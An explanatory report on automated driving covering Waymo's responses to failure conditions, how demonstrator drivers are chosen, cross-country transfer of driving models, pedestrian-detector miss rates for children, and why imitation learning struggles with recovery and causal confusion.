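Waymo has used two remedies for conditions that its cars handle badly. It withdraws the cars from the condition, which narrows the operational design domain, or it changes the system to handle the condition. Withdrawal works better when people can predict where the condition will occur.

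| Condition | Could the operator avoid it in advance? | What Waymo did | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Planned closures, if the information is current; all closures, only by leaving freeways | New software and better closure information in June, withdrawal in November | Eleven more incidents after the June changes |
| Floods on faster roads | Partly, from weather and known low spots | Withdrawal at risky times and places | Not clear from the recall report |
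| Police hand signals | Hardly ever | New software | No known repeat in the first month |
| Stopped school buses | Largely, by staying off the road at pick-up and drop-off times | New software | Further incidents |

A company can quickly withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly, even before it knows why they failed. Waymo imposed its flood limits on the day of the incident, without first having to find out whether the car had misjudged the water's depth or the danger. Limits are also easy to check when they follow a clear boundary, such as keeping driverless cars off freeways, whereas showing that the cars can handle closed lanes takes a great deal of evidence.

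But withdrawal can do far more harm than the problem it removes. Waymo couldn't reliably keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, so it stopped using the whole freeway network, even though closed lanes make up a small part of it. Passengers now have longer trips on ordinary streets, where there are more junctions and pedestrians. The cars also stop gaining driverless experience with closed lanes, although test drives with a specialist on board can replace some of it.

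New software keeps the service running and can deal with closures that nobody announced. But it works only if it fixes the actual cause, and the same failure can have several causes. Waymo fixed a planning rule for school buses, and two months later a remote agent's mistake sent a car past a school bus. Software changes can also create faults. The priority rule went wrong only after an update to another part of the system. Because these encounters are rare, a repair can look successful for weeks before the next failure, which makes it hard to decide when withdrawal should end.

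The two remedies work best in sequence, with the cars staying away until the developer has found the cause and tested a repair. Waymo did this on freeways in May and June, but the failures that followed suggest it missed something in its diagnosis or tests. For the school bus problem, it relied on a software update. Austin's school district asked the company to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, according to an email from Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations. A Waymo car still passed a bus at 7:55 on a January morning, so the company evidently hadn't stopped operating at those hours. The district's request seems reasonable, because the violations had continued after the update. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service on school days while it looked for the remaining causes.

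## Drivers and pedestrians unlike those in the training data

The meaning of a gap in a line of cars, unlike that of a school bus's stop arm, depends on who is driving. The gap may be an offer to merge or just the distance that local drivers normally keep, and an automated driving system has to learn which from recordings of people.

People have two roles in those recordings. The driver of the recording car is a demonstrator, whose actions an imitation policy copies. Everyone else within sensor range is a road user whose next move the system learns to predict. Developers can choose the demonstrators but not the other road users.

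If the drivers a car learns to imitate come from elsewhere, its driving won't fit local traffic, and it might pull out more boldly than local drivers expect. The car will also mispredict what people around it will do if the other road users in its training recordings come from elsewhere. An end-to-end model learns both how to drive and what to expect of others from the same recordings, so the two faults are hard to tell apart.

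### Who the demonstrators are

Research teams can instruct their own drivers, as nuPlan's did. Robotaxi operators publish little about who drives the cars that record their data. Carmakers that sell driver assistance can record their customers' driving, and accounts describe how two of these carmakers choose among those customers.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes Tesla's planner project, which by early 2023 had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. (Teslarati gives the figure as 10 million clips, which would be far more video.) Human graders picked out the videos in which the driver had handled the situation well. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

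The other account concerns the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla* reports that Lang Xianpeng, the company's vice president for driver-assistance research, said only 3% of its 800,000 owners qualified as demonstrators. That is about 24,000 people. Li Auto's teams set the standard through subjective evaluations. Even a highly skilled driver fails if they often brake or accelerate sharply, or if they trigger emergency braking.

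A filter like this may select for more than skill. Someone who commutes through a crowded old town has to brake hard more often than someone on an empty ring road, so a rule against hard braking could exclude data from crowded towns as well as from bad drivers. Lang did not break down the 3% by age, region or years of driving, and the passage on Tesla has no such breakdown of Tesla's five-star drivers.

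Including every driver in the training data would cause a different problem. InsideEVs reported that at a 2023 demonstration of Tesla's system, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said only 0.5% of people come to a full stop at stop signs. The car in the demonstration also slowed at a stop sign without halting. At that rate, 1,000 unfiltered recordings of drivers at stop signs would contain about five full stops. Graders could keep only those five, but the drivers in them may be unusual in other ways, such as having a police car behind them.

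Tesla's more recent footage also includes driving by the software. Carrier Management (2026) describes hundreds of workers in Utah who label good and bad driving in video from cars using Full Self-Driving. In those clips, the system often provides the example driving while a customer supervises.

The open dataset L2D is unusual in stating how experienced its drivers are. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* explains that the company fitted 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities with identical sensors and recorded both instructors and learners. The instructors have at least 10,000 hours of teaching experience, and the learners have driven for 10 to 50 hours. The instructors log the learners' mistakes in an app. In 38.1% of the logged incidents, the instructor had to use the car's second set of pedals, according to Yaak's *A novel test for autonomy*. L2D still doesn't give the drivers'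 ages, and a model trained on it alone would learn only from people who teach or are learning to drive in Germany.

### Predicting lane changes in Germany and Hong Kong

*Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a research model trained on drivers in one place can predict lane changes by drivers in another. The model uses two seconds of movement by one car and up to eight neighbours to predict whether that car will move left, move right or stay in its lane during the next four seconds.

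Drones recorded 16 hours of traffic above seven German highway sites and 13.8 hours above five in Hong Kong. They captured everyone who passed, so nobody selected the drivers for skill. Traffic keeps right in Germany and left in Hong Kong, so the team mirrored the data, assuming that drivers on the other side of the road behave the same way in mirror image. They also left out ramps and bends.

The paper's first version reported a collapse in accuracy when the model changed country. The revised version reports a much smaller loss.

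| Training data | German test, first version | German test, revised | Hong Kong test, first version | Hong Kong test, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.35% | 85.44% | 44.56% | 71.94% |
| Hong Kong | 39.43% | 81.96% | 77.64% | 75.63% |
| Both | 86.71% | 86.29% | 77.95% | 75.95% |

The low scores in the first version look suspicious. Half the samples show a car staying in its lane, so a model that always predicted this would score 50%, but both transferred models scored lower. The team then kept only cars averaging 20 to 30 metres per second, to match the speeds in the two countries. The Hong Kong model's accuracy in Germany fell to 23.37%, below the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random.

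Unfamiliar drivers should lower a model's accuracy towards chance, but not well below it. A score that low suggests the model reversed something, such as left and right, perhaps because of how the team processed the recordings. The smaller losses in the revised version fit this explanation but don't prove it.

In the revised version, the model trained on German drivers scored 85.44% on the German test and 71.94% on the Hong Kong test. Training in the wrong country doesn't account for all of that 13.5-point drop, because Hong Kong's drivers were harder to predict even for the model trained on them, which scored 75.63%. When both models took the same test, the one trained in the other country scored 3.7 points lower in Hong Kong and 3.5 points lower in Germany. The first version tested on about 660 samples per country, and in a test of that size 3.5 points is only 23 predictions, so chance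 could explain part of the loss.

Familiar roads could explain another part of the loss. The paper describes a plain 80/20 split of each dataset, not a geographic one, so the local model had probably trained on other cars at the same few sites, while the transferred model had no training data from those sites. De Cristofaro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether driving style or the road scenarios caused the loss.

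One of their examples shows how easily the two can be confused. In traffic jams, most Hong Kong drivers who changed lanes moved left, and most German drivers who did so moved right. But the outer lanes, meant for fast traffic, were moving faster in Hong Kong, while the slow lanes were moving faster in Germany. Drivers in both places may simply have been heading for the faster lane.

The model trained on both countries did about as well in each as the local model, even though its input didn't identify the country. This suggests that the same two seconds of movement seldom lead to opposite manoeuvres in the two places, at least on straight highways. The revised abstract attributes a score of up to 86.84% to joint training, but that score belongs to a model trained only on data from Germany and tested at 20 to 30 metres per second.

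### Twelve numbers for a driving culture

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define driving culture as the informal habits that drivers in a place share, beyond the traffic rules. Their research model tries to separate those habits from what drivers everywhere have in common. It rates an action a in a situation s by

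Q(s, a) = Ψ₁(s, a) × w₁ + … + Ψ₁₂(s, a) × w₁₂

The twelve values of Ψ describe the action's likely consequences, and the weights w represent how much drivers in one place care about each. The team first fits Ψ to German highway recordings with every weight set to 1. It then freezes Ψ and fits the twelve weights to recordings from China or the United States.

Suppose the model used only two features, progress and closeness to the car ahead. Holding speed has the values 1.0 and −0.8, and easing off has 0.6 and −0.2. With both weights at 1, holding speed scores 0.2 and easing off scores 0.4, so the model eases off. If fitting the weights to local recordings changes them to 1.5 and 0.5, holding speed scores 1.1 and easing off scores 0.8, so the model holds its speed. The real features are learned and don't have such clear names, but their weights work the same way. Fitting twelve numbers takes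 far less data than fitting a whole network.

Lu and colleagues report that 1.33% of the Chinese recordings, or 2.2% of the American ones, was enough to adjust the weights. Across sampled Chinese cases, the adjustment reduced the error in time to collision from 5.5 seconds with the German weights to 1.8 seconds.

The saving is harder to judge because the team measured it against a different kind of network trained only on local data. That network's error was 2.4 seconds with 80% of the Chinese data and 8.0 seconds with 30%. Some of the new model's advantage may come from its better design rather than from what it learned in Germany. Training the new model from scratch on the same 1.33% would show how much the German recordings contributed.

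#### Culture or congestion

The three sets of recordings also differ greatly in speed. Most German cars were travelling at 15 to 45 metres per second (54 to 162 km/h), while speeds in the Chinese and American tests were mostly between 0 and 25 metres per second (0 to 90 km/h). The team sorted the drivers in each country into thirds by speed and acceleration and called the lowest third "conservative". In China this group averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. Drivers going that slowly on a highway are almost certainly in a queue, so their speed doesn't show that they are cautious by temperament. The title of the paper that introduced the Chinese recordings includes the phrase "typical congestion scenarios".

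The weights that supposedly describe Chinese driving culture may therefore largely describe heavy traffic. Researchers could check this by adjusting the weights to German traffic jams and testing them in China. If these weights worked as well there as the Chinese ones, they would be capturing congestion. Comparing drivers from the three countries at the same speed and traffic density would also help.

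The model's average speeds are also weak evidence about driving culture. The German version, trained without Chinese data, averaged 2.2, 6.5 and 15.4 metres per second for the three groups, against recorded averages of 2.3, 6.7 and 15.1. The model receives the car's current speed as an input, so it can match a queue's speed without having learned local habits.

### A gap that means yes in one city and no in another

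Real differences in convention matter most when two drivers have to agree on who goes first. In two hypothetical cities, highway traffic moves at 20 metres per second and a car on a slip road is indicating to join. Drivers in the first city normally leave 20 metres between cars and drop back to 30 to let someone in. Drivers in the second normally leave 30 metres and drop back to 45, so a driver there who stays at 30 metres after seeing the indicator is refusing to let the car in.

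A policy trained to imitate drivers in the first city will take the 30-metre gap in the second. If the car is 5 metres long and merges into the middle, it has 12.5 metres in front and behind, or about 0.6 seconds at that speed. The driver behind was not planning to make room and has to brake hard. In the first city, a car using a policy trained in the second will wait for a 45-metre gap, which nobody there offers, until the slip road runs out.

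As with turning right on red, a policy trained on both cities could use a city label to tell the two 30-metre gaps apart. A few seconds of history might also be enough, because in the first city the gap has just grown from 20 metres to 30, while in the second it hasn't changed. The Germany and Hong Kong model receives two seconds of movement, which may be one reason a single version could handle both places.

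Lu and colleagues' model would handle this example poorly because it receives the time to collision with each neighbour instead of the distance. When both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, that time has no finite value whether the gap is 30 metres or 45, so no choice of the twelve weights could recover the distance at that moment.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

A driving system has to detect a pedestrian before it can predict what they will do, and it can fail at that first step. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an early audit of research detectors, found that they performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. They counted a pedestrian as missed if no detected box overlapped the true one by more than half. The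 table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |

The gap between children and adults is the most consistent result. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. However, the images contain only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults, and the night figure is based on about 70 of those children.

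The averages also hide large differences between detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and 5% of adults, while PRNet missed 61% and 45%. Switching from PRNet to Faster R-CNN would therefore protect children far more than reducing PRNet's miss rate for children to its 45% rate for adults, even though Faster R-CNN has a higher ratio between the two groups.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small. Both children and missed pedestrians tend to occupy few pixels. Children are also scarce in these images, at about 3% of the people labelled by age, and probably in the training data too. A sharper camera would help with size and more pictures of children with scarcity. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image would show whether size or scarcity matters more.

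The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly but significantly more often. The skin-tone labels come from a single American dataset with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

Their own study looked at posture, using about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The eight detectors they tested tended to miss people more often when they were side-on to the camera, had their legs together or had straight arms. Hiding the lower legs worsened detection more than hiding the head. The side-on result matters most for safety, because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. Side-on views were fairly common, at 31% of the sample, but the rest showed people facing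 towards or away from the camera, whose outlines are similar.

### From a missed detection to a crash

A detector that misses 44% of children in single images would not lead a car to hit 44% of the children it meets. Miss rates also depend heavily on the confidence a detector must reach before its result counts. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this threshold from 0 to 0.75, one detector's overall miss rate rose from 7% to 61%, and another's from 1% to 11%. A low threshold detects more people but also produces more false detections, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. The benchmark can't show what balance the developer of a deployed system chose.

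A car also processes many images as it approaches a child, and the system must detect the child early enough for the car to stop. If a detector processes ten images a second and each has an independent 44% chance of missing the child, the chance of missing the child for a full second is about 0.03%. Real misses aren't independent, since a child who is too small in one image is still small in the next. But the child appears larger as the car gets closer, and many robotaxis also have lidar and radar.

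Suppose a detector reliably finds people who appear at least 70 pixels tall in its camera image, and a 1.75-metre adult reaches that height at 30 metres away. A 1.2-metre child reaches it only at 20.6 metres. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 20.7 metres to stop, so it would stop about 9 metres short of the adult but just fail to stop before reaching the child. At 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres and would stop in time for both.

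A controller can reduce the danger to pedestrians by widening its safety margin, even if it detects them no better. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a research controller that does this for children and older people, using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The tests counted a conflict whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds. With 60 child pedestrians, a simple rule-based controller had 18 conflicts and a false-negative rate of 25%. The new controller had 10 conflicts and a rate of 7.5% when it used the same margin for all pedestrians. Multiplying the margin for children by 1.4 reduced conflicts to 4, while the false-negative rate stayed at 7.5%.

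The last improvement came entirely from how the car behaved around children, so a table of missed detections would not have shown it. The numbers are small, though, and they count conflicts rather than collisions. The car can also give children a wider margin only if it recognises them as children, which may be hardest in the distant or dark images where detectors miss children altogether.

For systems on public roads, the evidence on children is mostly anecdotal. Tesla's labellers occasionally saw near-misses with children playing in the street, according to Carrier Management. The system may have detected those children late, or detected them in time but misjudged where they would run. To compare the risk to children and adults, Tesla would have to publish how often its cars encounter and nearly hit each group.

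## Why learning from good driving leaves out mistakes and recoveries

Developers choose careful demonstrators so that the policy doesn't learn bad driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a statement about its Full Self-Driving system, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". But if the demonstrators never drift towards the kerb, their driving includes no examples of how to steer away from it. The car will still make mistakes of its own and have to recover from them.

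These two aims conflict only if developers must keep or discard each recording whole. Suppose a driver looks away, drifts half a metre towards a parked van, notices and steers back. The drift is a bad example to copy, but steering back is a good one that can be recorded only after a car has drifted. A filter that rejects the whole clip discards both. *RePO-VLA* (2026) makes the same distinction for robot arms. When an expert rescues a robot that is failing to fold a towel, the movements that led to the failure shouldn't count as expert behaviour, but the rescue is useful training data.

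The evidence on this comes from research models and driver assistance, not from deployed robotaxis.

### How a small steering error grows

A policy trained on drivers who stay within 20 centimetres of the lane centre might point the car one degree too far to the right while travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

1. After one second the car is 26 centimetres off its path, and after two seconds it is 52 centimetres off.
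2. The camera images now show the kerb closer and the lane lines at a different slant than in nearly all the recordings.
3. Training had almost no images like these on which to penalise bad steering, so the policy may correct too little or not at all.
4. The car moves further out, the images become even less familiar, and the next error is likely to be larger.

Careful drivers constantly make small steering corrections, so a policy trained on their driving can learn to correct a drift of a few centimetres. They rarely drift by half a metre, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover from that.

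More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recorded a person steering a kart in a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. Their imitation policy didn't improve with extra laps, because the laps were all very similar and included no recoveries. They had the same problem with Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy sometimes got stuck against one because it had no examples of getting unstuck.

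Newer models still have this weakness. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for plain imitation learning, even in photorealistic simulators.

### How fast the errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell had earlier proved a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the policy's average error rate in the situations that the expert met. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

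J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The policy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may be in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive and incur the maximum loss at up to T steps. Multiplying the probability of a mistake, roughly εT, by these T steps gives the square of T.

Ross and colleagues then introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the expert also labels situations that the policy gets itself into. Its bound is

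J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1)

u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, so u is small when the expert can recover within a few steps. ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy across all the situations met during the N rounds of training, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T.

If ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the extra cost under plain imitation can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, the full cost of ten steps. With DAgger, if u is 1 and the error rate is the same, it is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, ignoring constants. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the figures are 1,000 for plain imitation and 1 for DAgger. The plain imitation figure is then no guarantee, because 1,000 steps can't cost more than 1,000.

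These are worst-case bounds, not forecasts of how often a car will leave its lane. The comparison also somewhat favours DAgger, because ε_N covers harder situations than ε and will often be larger, and the constant term could easily exceed 0.1. The DAgger bound assumes an expert who can recover from the policy's mistakes, a strongly convex loss function, unlimited data in each round, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T.

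Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain imitation can also keep the growth of errors linear in the length of the task. Their result requires a logarithmic loss, a deterministic expert that the network can represent, and one policy shared across all time steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such results rely on measuring errors in a way that isn't achievable for continuous actions such as steering. They proved that with continuous actions, the errors of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps small disturbances.

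They also found that plain imitation avoids the exponential growth if the expert's recorded states are sufficiently "spread". For a car, that presumably means recordings from many positions and headings in the lane, which careful drivers won't provide unless asked.

### Asking an expert to correct the policy

DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary imitation of an expert. The policy then drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In the kart game, after 15 rounds of training with one lap per round, the policy never fell off the track.

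A developer can't let a half-trained policy drift towards a lorry on a public road to see how an expert would respond. One substitute is to record what happens when an expert takes over, as *TakeAD* (2025) does. For the recording to show a recovery, the expert has to take over after the situation has turned bad but while there is still a way out.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses simulated driving to judge whether a situation is still recoverable, and times the expert's takeover accordingly. It also restricts the expert to what the policy can see. Otherwise a simulator's expert might brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, and the policy would learn to brake for no visible reason. The resulting model's driving score was 5.0 points higher than that of SimLingo, an existing end-to-end model.

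### Disturbing the recorded path

Another remedy is to train on invented mistakes. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early research policy at Waymo. A policy trained by plain imitation on about 60 days of continuous human driving still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

The policy received a top-down drawing of the road instead of camera images, so the team could easily redraw a scene with the car in the wrong place. They moved the car up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human driver had ended up. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road. The team added penalties for both, which had been little use before because the real recordings contained no collisions. Each disturbed example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

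They then started the car off-centre or at an angle on the approach to a bend, in 20 variations. Plain imitation never recovered. With disturbances added, the car recovered only from the ten slower starts, and the two versions that also put less weight on copying the human recovered in all 20. Yet plain imitation matched the human path on ordinary recordings more closely than the best of these versions did, so an open-loop test would have ranked the worse driver higher.

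### Practice where the policy's actions take effect

Disturbances chosen by an engineer may not resemble the errors a policy makes. In a simulator, the policy can make its own errors. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used this approach for openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. They built two simulators from real recordings. One estimates the depth of each point in a recorded image and redraws the image from the car's new position. The other is a world model, a network that generates the next image from earlier images and the car's movement.

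The simulator also has to supply a correct action for positions that no human driver was in. Goff and colleagues trained a separate model that receives the recorded images and positions from a few seconds later, which show where the human driver ended up. This model plans a path from the policy's current position to that place, and the policy learns to imitate the path.

They tested steering in a third simulator, starting the car slightly off its normal position.

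| How the policy trained | Settled in its lane | Completed a lane change | Average path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Redrawn images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

As with ChauffeurNet, the policy closest to the recordings drove worst.

A group of 500 openpilot users then used both simulator-trained policies for about two months. They engaged the system for 48% of the distance with one policy and 52% with the other. People evidently found it useful, but they chose when to engage it and supervised it throughout, so these figures are weak evidence about safety. The policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control handled the speed.

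#### Steering improves, braking doesn't

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what each kind of training contributed to a later version of openpilot. They tested it in 433 scenes rebuilt from recordings, scoring each from 0 to 1. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from its route.

After training on recorded driving, including artificially disturbed positions, the policy scored 0.766 on average. The team then let it drive in other rebuilt scenes, while a program with access to the map computed a path back to the lane from each error. After five rounds of this, the average was 0.907. Removing the corrections from the final training lowered the score by 0.117, and removing the disturbed examples while keeping the corrections lowered it by 0.063, so neither remedy fully replaces the other. In a test on earlier versions, imitating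 the human recordings of the practice scenes lowered the score by 0.071, because the human driver had been in a different position at a different moment and their next action was often wrong for the policy.

After training on steering corrections, the policy left the road or its route in 16 scenes, down from 56, but it still had 15 at-fault front collisions. That isn't surprising, because the corrections didn't include slowing down. Learning to recover from its own drift doesn't prepare a policy for a car that cuts across its path. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after reinforcement learning inside a world model, so practice may also help with traffic if the training targets it.

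### Braking because the car was already braking

Recordings of good driving can also hide the reason for an action. A careful driver brakes early for a stop sign, so for most of the approach the sign is in view and the car is already slowing. A policy that receives the car's recent motion could predict the next action from either the sign or the motion, but it is easier to learn to keep braking whenever the car is already braking. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a policy may never stop at a stop sign when it drives by itself, because no human has started the braking.

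This is causal confusion, where the policy has learned to rely on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of what causes it. Recordings of good drivers hardly ever include the example that would distinguish the two, a car that reaches the sign too fast and then brakes hard.

Giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites an experiment in a realistic video game in which one policy received the car's past positions and another did not. The policy with past positions predicted held-out recordings better. When the policies drove, however, it went about half as far as the other and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the counts varied widely. An open-loop test doesn't expose this fault because the past motion in the recording always comes from the human driver.

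The same shortcut can keep a stopped car from moving again. In recordings, a car at low speed is usually not accelerating, so a policy that stops at a red light may stay there when the light turns green. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found this in simulation and named it the inertia problem.

Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of their training examples, which forced the policy to use other cues. Their final model behaved correctly in all 20 test scenes with the stop sign and in the same scenes without it. But a new shortcut can appear wherever the data allow one. Goff and colleagues found that their redrawn images became more distorted the further the car had strayed, and that a policy could infer its position from the distortion, so they had to limit how much information the image network passed on. *Deploying Embodied Model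 with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls causal confusion a persistent hazard of imitation learning, because each known case has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious one of asking an expert, as in DAgger.

### Which human errors a policy copies

Human errors differ in how they reach the training data, and so in what they do to the policy.

| Human error | In the training data | Likely effect on the policy |
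|---|---|---|
| Drifting out of lane, misjudging a gap, braking too late | Rare, and filters remove much of it | It doesn't copy the error but has few examples of recovery |
| Speeding, rolling through stop signs, following too closely | Common, and often smooth enough to pass a filter | It may copy the habit |
| Drowsiness, drunkenness, looking at a phone | Only the resulting movements appear | It has no such condition, but could copy the movements |

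Habits are the hardest of these to keep out, because imitation treats whatever most drivers do as correct. At the rate Tesla reported, 995 of 1,000 unfiltered recordings would show a rolling stop. Suppose those 995 drivers pass the sign at 5 km/h and the other five stop. A policy trained to minimise its squared error will then aim for the average speed, 4.975 km/h, and a policy that picks the most common behaviour will pass at 5 km/h, so neither will stop.

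The closest thing to a documented case is the rolling stop in Tesla's 2023 demonstration. According to InsideEVs, Musk said the company had trained the system artificially to obey the sign because regulators insisted. That suggests ordinary imitation had produced the rolling stop. Still, it was one stop by a driver-assistance system, and the car may have misjudged where to halt. Training the same model with and without examples of rolling stops would show whether imitation was the cause. If a developer programs a car to exceed the speed limit, however, that is a design decision rather than a learned habit, though an onlooker couldn't tell the difference.

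Other violations are weaker evidence. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation that covers reports of Full Self-Driving going through red lights. People run red lights too, but in some of these incidents the car seems to have stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the system may have misread the signal there.

A machine's clearest advantage over human drivers is that it doesn't get drowsy. It can still learn a tired driver's late braking if the developer leaves those recordings in the training data. Other drivers also get tired, so it has to cope with one who drifts into its lane, even if the drivers it learned from never had to.

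## How simulated traffic omits or reproduces other drivers' mistakes

An automated car has to handle other drivers' mistakes as well as its own. Developers can't ask someone to run a red light in front of a test car on a public road, so they mostly stage such mistakes in simulation, where computer programs drive the other cars. If those programs never make mistakes, the automated car gets no practice at handling them, and a test can't show whether it would cope.

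Almost all the evidence on this comes from research models and open-source driving software, not from deployed robotaxis.

### What people get wrong

*What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) sorts the driver errors behind more than 5,000 American crashes into five categories. In each crash, at least one vehicle needed towing and emergency medical services came to the scene. The three researchers worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

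| Error | Examples | Share of crashes | What a nearby automated car might face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, recognising a hazard too late | 23% with no other kind of error | A car pulls out as if the road were empty |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% | A car drifts over the centre line and keeps going |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% | A car runs a red light |
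| Execution and performance | Choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% | A car swerves round a cyclist and comes back too far |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, or another driver's speed or intention | 17% | A car turns across the automated car's path |

The study's best-known result is that automated cars might prevent only about a third of crashes. Mueller and colleagues assumed that these cars would perceive hazards better than people and would never be incapacitated, but would otherwise make the same errors. Such cars would avoid the 23% of crashes that involved only perception errors and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. The other 67% could remain. (The last three rows add up to more than that because one crash can involve several errors.)

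The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), it optimistically assumes that every vehicle on the road is automated and that the sensors work perfectly. But it is also pessimistic, because a crash in which the driver was speeding and looking away counts among the 67%, even if noticing the hazard in time would have prevented it.

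A consortium of self-driving companies and researchers objected that the avoidable share of crashes rises to 72% if automated cars also obey speed limits and other traffic laws, as Fudzilla reported. Adding speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%) to the original third gives a similar figure. The consortium's point largely agrees with Cicchino's, who said the aim was to show that without dealing with the other errors, self-driving cars "won't deliver massive safety benefits", according to Claims Journal's *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020). Waymo's robotaxis seem to avoid far more than a third. The company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

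Automated systems can make these errors too. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to IIHS, the system first had trouble identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross and to take the right evasive action.

As long as people drive, they will keep making all five kinds of error around automated cars. Building a realistic simulator requires knowing how often people make each one. The IIHS study can't be used to work this out because it includes only errors that ended in a crash, and not, for example, a driver looking down for two seconds on an empty road. According to slides by Mueller (2021), the crashes happened from 2005 to 2007, between 6 a.m. and midnight. Few drivers had smartphones then, and drunk driving is common in the early hours that were left out, so the study probably understates distraction and incapacitation.

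### Why simulated drivers rarely make these errors

The simplest simulated drivers follow a formula. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a car's acceleration is

a = a_max × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²)

where v is its speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap it would like, which grows with its speed. Suppose the car under test cuts in five metres ahead of one of these cars while both are travelling at 15 metres per second. With typical settings (a_max of 1 metre per second squared, and a desired gap of 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of driving), s\* is 24.5 metres. The formula then makes the simulated car brake at about 23 metres per second squared, more than twice what real brakes can manage. Unless the simulator caps the braking, a dangerous cut-in passes without a crash.

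A rule-based simulated driver reacts instantly and never looks away from the road. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these models "overly accommodating".

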